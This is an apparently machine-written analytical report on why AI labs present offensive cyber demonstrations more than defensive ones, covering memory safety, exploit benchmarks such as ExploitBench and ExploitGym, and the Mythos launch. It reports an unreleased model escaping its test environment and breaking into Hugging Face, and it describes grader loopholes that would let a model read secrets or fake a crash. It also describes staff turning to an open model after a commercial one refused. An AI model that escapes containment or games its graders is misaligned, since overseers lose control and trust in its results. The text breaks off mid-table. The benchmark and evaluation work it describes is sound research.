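# Why AI capability showcases favor offensive demonstrations over defensive ones

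## What counts as an offensive or a defensive demonstration

AI companies regularly show what their models can do through launch posts, research posts, conference talks, competition results and system cards, the documents that labs release with a model to report its test results and risks. Any such public presentation is a showcase. In computer security, a showcase can show a model breaking into software or protecting it, and a common impression is that the leading labs mostly show the breaking in. People who hold this view can point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Whether the impression is right depends on what counts as an attack, which is hard to decide because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

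### One flaw, from discovery to update

Suppose a web browser, a messaging app and the software of a hospital scanner all read image files with the same small library, a piece of shared code written in the programming language C. The library reads the dimensions stored at the start of the file, sets aside enough memory for an image of that size and copies the image data in. But the programmer forgot to check that the data fits. If the file holds more data than its dimensions allow for, the library keeps copying past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever the program had stored next to it.

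The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. It may go unnoticed for ten years before an engineer at the browser company, a criminal, or an AI model used by either finds it. The discovery alone does not harm anyone or make anyone safer.

An attacker who finds the flaw, or a tester who wants to show that it matters, then builds an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to gain access or control. Here the exploit is a picture that gives its sender control of the phone that receives it. This is a realistic result of such a small mistake. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that one error, perhaps a single line among millions, can be enough for an attacker to take over a whole system.

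A finder with good intentions tells the library's maintainers, who write a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is a single line comparing two numbers. It protects customers who use the browser, the app or the scanner only once that product's maker has added it and they have installed the update. For Android, Google's phone operating system, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives 90 days as the industry's standard window for patching. But Watson and colleagues note that known memory flaws can survive for years in systems that have not been updated or cannot be, and the hospital scanner may well be one of them. Meanwhile the patch is public, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards from it to an exploit. Anthropic gave this in 2026 as a reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits by its model Claude Fable 5. If an attack reaches the hospital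 before the update does, the remaining defense is for the security staff to notice the scanner sending data somewhere new and disconnect it.

Two other kinds of work could have kept the flaw off the phone. One would have been to rewrite the library in Rust, a language that tracks the size of each block of memory and stops the program before a copy can write past the end. The malicious picture would then crash the app, but its sender would gain no control. Google has done this kind of rewrite in Chromium, the open-source base of its Chrome browser, where according to Vander Stoep the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts are now in Rust.

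Or someone could have kept the C code and proved it correct. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do, and a computer verifies a mathematical proof that the program meets it. For the image library, the specification might be that no file, however malformed, can make the code write outside the memory it set aside. A proof covers every possible picture, including one that testers could miss after trying a million others. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that does this work, compares it to the Pythagorean theorem, which people establish by proof rather than by measuring triangles. Because the code lacked the check, the proof would have failed, and the engineers would have learned of the problem before release.

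A proof covers only what the specification covers. An image library could meet a specification about memory alone and still display every picture upside down. Cost also limits the method. Galois advises against verifying whole systems and suggests that an airline prove the flight controls correct and use a lighter method for the entertainment system.

### Memory safety and the 70% figure

The C library lacked memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) separates two requirements. Code must stay inside the bounds of the block of memory it is using, which the image library failed to do. It must also stop using a block once the program has released it, since the space may then hold something else. Both requirements are harder to meet when several parts of a program run at once and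 share memory.

Most languages in use today are memory-safe, usually because they have a garbage collector, which tracks memory and reclaims what the program no longer needs. Garbage collection slows programs and uses extra memory. Operating systems and network software often cannot tolerate this overhead, so programmers have written them in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Modern C++ has constructs that check bounds, but programmers have to choose to use them, and Microsoft found this difficult to enforce across a large body of code. Rust guarantees memory safety without a garbage collector, largely by rejecting suspect code before the program runs.

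The most quoted figure in this area is that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) attributes it to Matt Miller's talk at that year's BlueHat IL security conference. The figure covers the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes and enters each year in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws. The share had stayed roughly the same for over a decade, despite code review, training and steadily improving automated analysis.

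This number covers only flaws that one company learned of and fixed, and much of that company's code is in C and C++. People apply it more broadly, but it is not the share of all flaws in all software. Still, the figures for other large systems of the same kind are close to it. Watson and colleagues put memory errors at around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in Windows, Linux, Android, iOS and Chromium over more than two decades.

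Android has since left that group. Its developers began writing new code in safer languages, and in 2025 memory errors fell below 20% of its vulnerabilities for the first time. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, against 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The exact ratio means little, because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines and people have had more years to find flaws in the older code, but the gap is wide enough to remain after large corrections. The Rust flaw was in an image reader, and the team caught it before public release. It was possible because Rust relaxes some of its checks in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

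The same statistic means that more than 80% of Android's new vulnerabilities now have causes that memory safety doesn't address. A memory-safe program can still accept a forged password or show one customer's records to another. Log4Shell, a vulnerability that security teams rushed to fix in December 2021, was in a library written in Java, which is a memory-safe language. Translating that library into Rust would not by itself have removed the mistake.

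Cost has been the main obstacle to translation. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, and several billion lines of C and C++ are in use. The Great Refactor, a proposal to move widely used open-source code into Rust, is based on the hope that AI will make translation cheaper.

### Six kinds of security work

The image library story contains six kinds of work, and sorting showcases by kind is more informative than asking whether a lab is "doing offense". The last column of the table gives the categories Anthropic uses to decide which requests Claude Fable 5 should refuse. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

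| Kind of work | What it yields for the image library | Side | Anthropic's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | A picture that takes over the phone | Offensive | High-risk dual use |
| Flaw finding | Knowledge that the check is missing | Disputed | High-risk dual use if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, otherwise low-risk |
| Patching | The added check | Defensive | Benign, for simple or already known flaws |
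| Detecting and responding | A disconnected scanner | Defensive | Benign |
| Translating | The same library in Rust | Defensive | Benign |
| Proving | A guarantee that covers every file | Defensive | Not listed |

An offensive demonstration is a showcase whose headline result is an exploit or a simulated attack. A defensive demonstration is one whose headline result is a form of protection: a patch, a detected attack, a safer rewrite or a proof. Exploits count as offensive even when they are built for legitimate purposes, for example by penetration testers whom organizations hire to attack their systems. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from criminal exploitation by who does the work and under what authorization, so "offensive" here describes the result shown and does not imply wrongdoing.

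Many showcases combine offense and defense. A lab may find a flaw, build an exploit to prove the flaw is real, and then send the maintainers a patch. Classifying such a case by its headline is crude, but labs choose their own headlines, and that choice is the subject of this report.

Finding vulnerabilities is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy report on giving defenders privileged access to AI tools, lists vulnerability research as an offensive capability, along with exploitation and the manipulation of people, and secure development as a defensive one. The report also acknowledges that the two categories overlap a great deal, since attackers and defenders can both use a system that probes a network for weaknesses.

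Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, criticizes AI policy discussions for picturing defenders as people who watch for intrusions and respond to them. He argues that engineers who look for flaws in their own code before release are also defenders, and that rules written without them in mind could slow them down while doing nothing to stop attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, also counts developers who test and patch their products as part of the defense. He adds that defenders, unlike attackers, build the systems on which the contest takes place. If AI helped them make more of those systems provably secure, even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways in. Lohn finds the field too varied to conclude that AI favors one side overall.

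Anthropic's rules treat finding software flaws as partly defensive and partly offensive. The company repeats the security profession's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly, but it tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Its program for verified security professionals places "vulnerability triage and validation", the checking and ranking of suspected flaws, in a tier called Defense Access, and exploit development in a separate Red Team tier.

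Finding a flaw can help either attackers or defenders. Whether the discovery of the missing check in the image library leads to harm or benefit depends on whether the maintainers hear of it before an attacker does, and then on whether the hospital installs the update. That is a good reason to count flaw finding separately and see how much the balance between offensive and defensive demonstrations changes when it is classified as one or the other.

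### Differential development

The balance between these kinds of work matters beyond computer security because of differential development, the idea of deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because someone will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable, but that governments and funders can still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. In his view, they should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Ideally, defenses are in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers.

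Bostrom called advances that help offense and defense equally "neutral" for security, except when responsible countries make them, because he thought those countries could gain an edge over potential enemies. Flaw finding may be neutral in this sense, and a lab that gives a flaw-finding model to trusted defenders first is relying on a similar exception.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for governments and research funders, using low-emission energy as the model. They distinguish defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes, which do the same job as a riskier technology. A Rust library that replaces a C library is a fair example of a substitute. The approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and to have some control over its timing, and they find that both are possible only sometimes.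 The 2022 version presented the approach as a "responsible innovation principle", but the December 2023 revision more modestly offers it as "one lens" among others.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea its popular name, "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralization or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Cyber defense was one of its four fields. In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called for tools that inherently help people build and protect more than they help people destroy. Translation and proof easily meet that standard, exploits do not, and flaw finding could go either way. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety, who argued that if very powerful AI is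 only a few years away, speeding up good technologies will not be enough and someone must also slow the bad ones.

For AI labs, the idea raises the question of whether companies that present exploits more often than rewrites and proofs are developing these skills in the wrong order, or whether what they present is a poor guide to what they build. The answer depends on why they present attacks, and there are four possible explanations. The first is that attacks bring a lab attention, customers and influence that a proof would not. The second is that it is much easier to score whether an exploit worked than whether a rewrite is faithful or a specification complete. The third, which is more favorable to the labs, is that they have a duty to report dangerous skills, and an exploit is the clearest evidence of one. The fourth is that the premise is mistaken, because much of what looks like offense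 is finding flaws, which is already defense.

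## The view that attacks bring attention, customers and influence

The least flattering of the four explanations is that labs showcase attacks because attacks bring them attention, customers and influence. A working exploit makes news and alarms people, and an alarmed bank or ministry may buy a lab's models or give more weight to its views on policy. A proof that an image library is correct is unlikely to have these effects. A security professional and the head of a rival company have both argued this, but only one of their complaints assumes that the labs exaggerated.

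### Two complaints

The security teacher Taggart gives the fuller version in Taggart Tech's essay *Shiny, Sharp Objects* (July 2026). He writes that most newcomers to security, when asked what job they want, will name penetration testing or red-teaming, both attacking roles. Attack drew him in too, and he still thinks that people with strong offensive skills make the best defenders. But he worries that people who think only about attack forget that its purpose is to improve defense.

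He then asks why the makers of language models have "so conspicuously ignored direct defense in their proofs of value". In his view, the public hears only about models that find and exploit vulnerabilities, and patching is often an afterthought. XBOW uses AI to attack its clients' websites, and he asks where the company's defensive counterpart is. He also asks where he can read Anthropic's white paper on how many attacks its models have stopped.

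His main example is from the same month. OpenAI had reported that an unreleased model, running without its usual restrictions, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face credited AI agents with helping it work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Taggart thinks there was little to the method. The staff gave the logs to a commercial model, which refused the task, and then told the open model GLM 5.2 to analyze the dataset. He sees this as cleaning up after a loss. He grants that AI has helped defenders elsewhere. He says his friends use it to sort security alerts much faster, and he has used it to take malware apart in minutes instead of hours.

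The essay gives two explanations that are easy to confuse. The first is that people love dangerous things and labs cater to that taste. The second, "admission-by-omission", is that labs show no live defense because their models are still bad at it. If the second is right, labs are showing what works, and marketing has little to do with the pattern.

Taggart's "direct defense" also leaves out some of the work that other critics want more of, such as translation into Rust and formal verification. He objects that the showcases are all about source code, and he wants to see models stopping intruders. Translation and verification are source-code work too, so a lab could publish many examples of both without giving him what he asks for.

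Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also accused Anthropic of inflating its annualized revenue by $8 billion. Both companies were considering stock market listings at the time, and Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue, $30 billion, had passed OpenAI's $25 billion. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the description of Anthropic a caricature.

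Altman has used alarming language himself. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and a podcast appearance where he compared building it to the Manhattan Project. If talk of danger is marketing, OpenAI has been doing it since before Anthropic was founded. Altman's charge against Anthropic could still be true, but his word adds little to the evidence for it.

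Taggart accepts that the models are dangerous and objects to what the labs choose to build and show. The phrase "fear-based marketing" suggests a different complaint, that the danger is at least partly a sales pitch. Evidence that a model can do what its maker reports would greatly weaken that complaint but hardly affect Taggart's.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The launch post, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced the model together with a program for lending it to defenders. The company reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, and it described three:

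- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong;
- several flaws in the core of Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

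Only the last of these is clearly an exploit. The other two are closer to flaw finding, and the post's full title is about securing critical software. A more technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), put much more weight on exploits. Most of the writers belong to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous skills. They repeated an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and had succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also described colleagues with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

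Anthropic withheld the model and nearly all the details of the vulnerabilities it had found. More than 99% of them had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents that let anyone who later sees the documents check that they match. They promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw and acknowledged that outsiders would find some of the claims hard to verify until then.

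The claim of "thousands" depended partly on the model's own judgment of how serious each flaw was. Anthropic paid professional security contractors to check 198 of the reports, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sent the flaws that looked most severe to human reviewers first, so the sample may not be typical of the rest, and Carlini and colleagues made their estimate of the total conditional on the results holding up.

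Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), and three sell security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The others were Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 others, which Anthropic did not name, also received access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organizations that support open-source security.

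### How the press, banks and governments reacted

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, responded quickly by calling Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought these were the wrong executives to call but was glad somebody was calling a meeting. Platformer collected reports that officials had urged the banks to test the model on their own systems and that British financial regulators were rushing to assess the risk. It also cited a report that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned technology executives about the security of AI models before the launch, so at least some of the government's concern came earlier.

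Policy researchers soon began writing about Mythos too. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* said the launch and similar announcements by other leading AI companies had together prompted much speculation.

Some people were skeptical from the first days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, quoted one of them in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. This skeptic disliked being told about a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate, and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", but did not dispute all the results. Marcus himself thought a system could do harm even if it fell well short of general intelligence.

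It is unclear whether a safer rewrite would have drawn a response like this one, because nobody seems to have documented the reaction to one well enough to compare. That includes Google's rewrite of giflib, a library for reading GIF images. Even a good record would settle little, because rewriting one library affects only the programs that use it, while Anthropic was describing flaws in every major operating system. Separating the appeal of attacks from the size of the news would require a defensive announcement on the same scale.

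Coverage of Mythos provides some indirect evidence. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, a reading list on the model, includes a news story by Mozur and Satariano whose headline is about "global alarms" and emergency responses by central banks and intelligence agencies. The list's accounts of defensive work come from the companies that did it. In one, Firefox engineers reported fixing more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The list is one person's selection, not a survey of the press, but it suggests that journalists may produce some of the unevenness people attribute to labs, since the headline led with alarm even though Anthropic's own title led with defense.

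### Whether the claims were hype

The best public test of the hype charge is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on June 11, 2026, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic had described a leap both in finding vulnerabilities and in exploiting them, and Epoch AI examined the two claims separately.

To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some critics had argued that the two models were roughly equal. Epoch AI attributed this view to early comparisons, several of which used a preliminary version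 of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, while others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, also found Claude Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

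The evidence was less clear on finding vulnerabilities. No good benchmark existed, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily audited piece of networking software, had already run other AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went deeper than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

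Even after a rough adjustment for price, Opus 4.6 trails Mythos Preview much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. In a test Mowshowitz cites, Opus found what it was looking for 14% of the time and Mythos 83%, while Opus turned its finds into exploits less than 1% of the time and Mythos 72.4%. He also puts the price of Mythos at roughly five times that of Opus. For the same money, five independent attempts with Opus would find the flaw at least once about 53% of the time, which is not so far behind Mythos, but would produce an exploit less than 5% of the time. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so these numbers somewhat overstate Opus's chances, but the gap in exploiting is too large for that to matter.

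In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had made an alarming video about the launch, put himself at "50/50". That is defensible for the model's skills as a whole, but the evidence on exploits favors Anthropic.

Exploiting was the skill that had changed, which counts against the view that Anthropic led with attacks because they are frightening. A month earlier, as Carlini and colleagues recall, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Any honest account of what was new in April would have had to feature exploits, whatever the writer hoped to sell. The company's earlier statement is also some evidence against Taggart's suspicion that models cannot do defensive work, at least for patching.

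None of this refutes Taggart's main complaint. A company can report a true result because it will attract attention, and can decide months beforehand which skills to measure and write about. Knowing who does the measuring and who might buy can help explain that choice.

### Testers, vendors and launch partners

AI labs hire outside firms to test their models' computer security skills, and two of the firms that come up most often specialize in attack. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, builds simulated operations in which a model must carry out an entire attack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published results from its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the labs' figures are comparable. The other firm, XBOW, had access to Mythos Preview, compared six leading models on a private test of website attacks and titled its evaluation *Mythos for Offensive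 Security*. Of the fifteen groups of tests in Epoch AI's index, only one explicitly concerns defense, a Microsoft test in which a model reads threat reports and writes rules for detecting the threats.

Firms that sell simulated attacks produce results about attacks, and they presumably want labs to keep ordering them. These firms may therefore help tilt the published record toward attacks. But a lab that only wanted to know how dangerous its model was would hire the same firms, so one can't infer a lab's motive from the contracts.

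Where labs publish the scores is more informative. Anthropic put its CyScenarioBench results in the launch post for Mythos 5, the successor it released in June. The new model completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the cheaper Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero, and the companies published those results in their safety reports. With so few cases, this difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if a high score on an attack test is partly a selling point. The zeros also show that labs publish unimpressive attack results.

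The launch partners had commercial interests too. News of a powerful new threat is good for business at CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits run out. According to Platformer, Anthropic pays all three a share of the revenue it earns through them. A free trial followed by paid use is a common way to win business customers, but that need not have been the purpose of the credits, since defenders would have needed them either way.

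These ties weaken one popular argument for taking the launch at face value. Mowshowitz wrote that if all the major security firms working with Anthropic agree that the danger is real, he believes them, but some of those firms profit when people believe it. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, and its own customers would need protection from such models. On the other hand, several software makers admitted that an AI model had found many serious flaws in their products, which does not obviously benefit them. The British institute's tests and curl's lukewarm report are better evidence than statements from either group, because neither the institute nor the curl project had a product to sell.

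### Governments as customers

Anthropic cannot have won its business with the US military through exploits by Mythos Preview, because that business was almost two years old when the model appeared. In a statement on its dispute with the Defense Department, the company says it has supported the armed forces since June 2024 and describes itself as the first frontier AI lab to put models on the government's classified networks.

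By then the relationship had badly deteriorated. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", stop doing business with it and make the department's vendors do the same. Anthropic maintained that the designation covered only the direct use of Claude in the department's contracts, not a contractor's other business with Anthropic.

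The launch changed how parts of the government dealt with the company. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that within ten days the White House was discussing using Mythos in federal agencies, and that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on April 17. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency was already using the model. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the department that was calling Anthropic a risk.

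Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, and noted that other organizations with access mostly used it to scan their own systems for vulnerabilities, so the NSA's interest doesn't prove that offensive demonstrations bring in offensive customers. The agency with the clearest defensive mission is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services protect themselves. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA had no access, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. A critic could fairly ask why a program for defenders reached the NSA before CISA. The sources don't give the reason, and the feud with the administration may have mattered as much as anything Anthropic wanted.

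Anthropic openly sought influence. In the Glasswing announcement, it argued that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", and it offered to help governments assess and reduce the risks. Companies often say such things in launch posts, but this one had a more attentive audience than usual, most likely because of the alarm over Mythos.

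The attention also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 a government order led it to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought investors should have expected this, because anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people will attract the government's interest. He predicted that the two sides would reconcile within 48 hours and be in dispute again six weeks later. He also thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars.

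In October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes toward it could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that such warnings are routine, particularly for government contractors. But few companies that issue them have had their main products forced offline four months earlier, as Anthropic had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, also lists national security among the fields of expertise for the trust that will elect most of its board. That is consistent with a company expecting to deal with governments for a long time, whether or not it had ever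 published an exploit.

If the April launch was meant to win over the US government, the results after six months were mixed at best. Anthropic could still have had that motive and misjudged the effect. But anyone who explains the launch by its commercial benefits also has to count the losses.

### Whether defense sells

Security companies earn billions of dollars a year from defensive products, as Taggart acknowledges, so the simplest version of this explanation, that labs show attacks because nobody will pay for defense, is wrong. Several of Anthropic's listed partners sell such products. A lab that wanted to impress corporate security departments would have good reason to show them a model that defends systems.

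Taggart argues that demonstrating attacks sells defense, because customers buy protection after hearing about exotic and sophisticated threats. This explanation fits the Mythos launch much better than the first one. Anthropic told the public about exploits and then offered companies a way to find and fix their own flaws, so its customers were buying defense. By October, its program for verified security professionals included its most capable models.

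This view also suggests why some kinds of defense might appear in showcases less often than others, though this is more speculative. A vendor can charge every year for monitoring a network, and the service seems more valuable as threats increase. A C library rewritten in Rust needs less monitoring, and if it is open-source, everyone benefits without paying. So a company could profit from defense and still have little commercial reason to advertise the kind that removes a danger permanently. In its launch post, Anthropic promised that models like Mythos would be invaluable for "producing new software with far fewer security bugs", but all three examples it went on to describe were flaws in old software.

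## The view that attacks are easier to score

A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, but nobody can directly observe that a piece of software is safe. Labs may therefore present more attacks than defenses because attacks are easier to score, a reason that has little to do with customers. Their models might even improve faster at attack, because training also depends on scoring.

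*Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Montenegro, an analyst at the Futurum Group, which advises technology companies, thinks better models won't close the gap, because attackers can easily test whether they have succeeded and defenders can't. This is his opinion, but readers can check most of the reasoning themselves.

### One success against every possible input

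As Montenegro says, a successful exploit proves that software is exploitable, but a failed one never proves that it is safe. A model can show that the image library with the missing check is unsafe by producing one picture that takes over one phone, even if it failed 500 times beforehand. Showing that the library is safe means establishing a claim about every file that anyone could ever send. Failed attacks don't establish that, since the next attacker may be better.

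Testing a sample of files can't prove that a translated library always matches the original. Suppose a model has translated the library into Rust, and the old and new versions produce the same picture from each of 3,000 random image files. If the versions disagreed on one file in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 tests would miss it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests.

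Even that holds only for files drawn in the same way as the test files, and attackers do not choose files at random. If the translation goes wrong only when a certain number in the file has one particular value out of 4.3 billion, 3,000 random tests have about one chance in 1.4 million of hitting it. An attacker who reads the code can find that value directly. Automated tests ran the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

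### How three attack graders work

A grader is the procedure for deciding whether a model has succeeded at a task. Many older security benchmarks counted a crash as success, although crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code up to running code of the attacker's choice.

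The 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the patch that fixed it and a set of programming tools. It then has 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by one action, and can submit any number of attempts. The grader checks whether a submission triggers the flaw by running it on the flawed and fixed versions of V8 and comparing the results. For most of the higher capabilities, the grader generates a random value that the submission can read or change only if it has the control being tested. It runs this test three times with the memory rearranged, and gives credit only if all three rounds succeed. No human or AI judge takes part, and each check takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

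Attack is easier to score than defense partly because people have put a lot of work into scoring it. Lee and Brumley's grader is easy to run, but to build it they added about 1,000 lines of code to V8's test program and wrote a server of about 2,600 lines. They also had to close two loopholes in early prototypes that would have let a model read the grader's secrets from disk or fake the signal of a crash. The check for the top capability relies on a peculiarity of V8, so another browser engine would need its own check.

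In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top capability on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the standard setup, although GPT-5.5 did once when running inside OpenAI's coding tool. The Mythos attempts cost $204 each on average, about four times as much as GPT-5.5's.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler test and a much wider range of targets. It collects 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each target computer holds a freshly generated secret that a model can get only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have, so submitting the right secret shows that the model has broken in.

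The researchers had asked the models to exploit a particular flaw, but the models often found another way in. Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw for 120. A captured secret shows that a model can break in but not how, so Wang and colleagues had AI judges read the record of each successful attempt. On 58 cases that human experts had labeled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other 56 times. In both of its mistakes, the second judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. It was the only judge for the Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 runs, which Anthropic carried out, so the 157 may be slightly too high.

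A low score is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw and some of the 898 may be impossible to exploit. Each model also had only one attempt per flaw, with a two-hour limit. The researchers ran these main tests with standard defenses switched off. When they switched the defenses on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview succeeded again in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

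SCONE-bench scores models by how much money they can steal in a simulation from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The model has to find a flaw in the contract and exploit it, and the grader converts the stolen funds into dollars at the exchange rate on the day real attackers exploited the same contract. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. The total depends heavily on how much money each contract held, so it is a better measure of possible damage than of skill.

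### What the newest scores mean

In June, Epoch AI named ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the new benchmarks that could still separate the leading models. ExploitBench did not do so for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, less than four months after Lee and Brumley's paper. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared several models:

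| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
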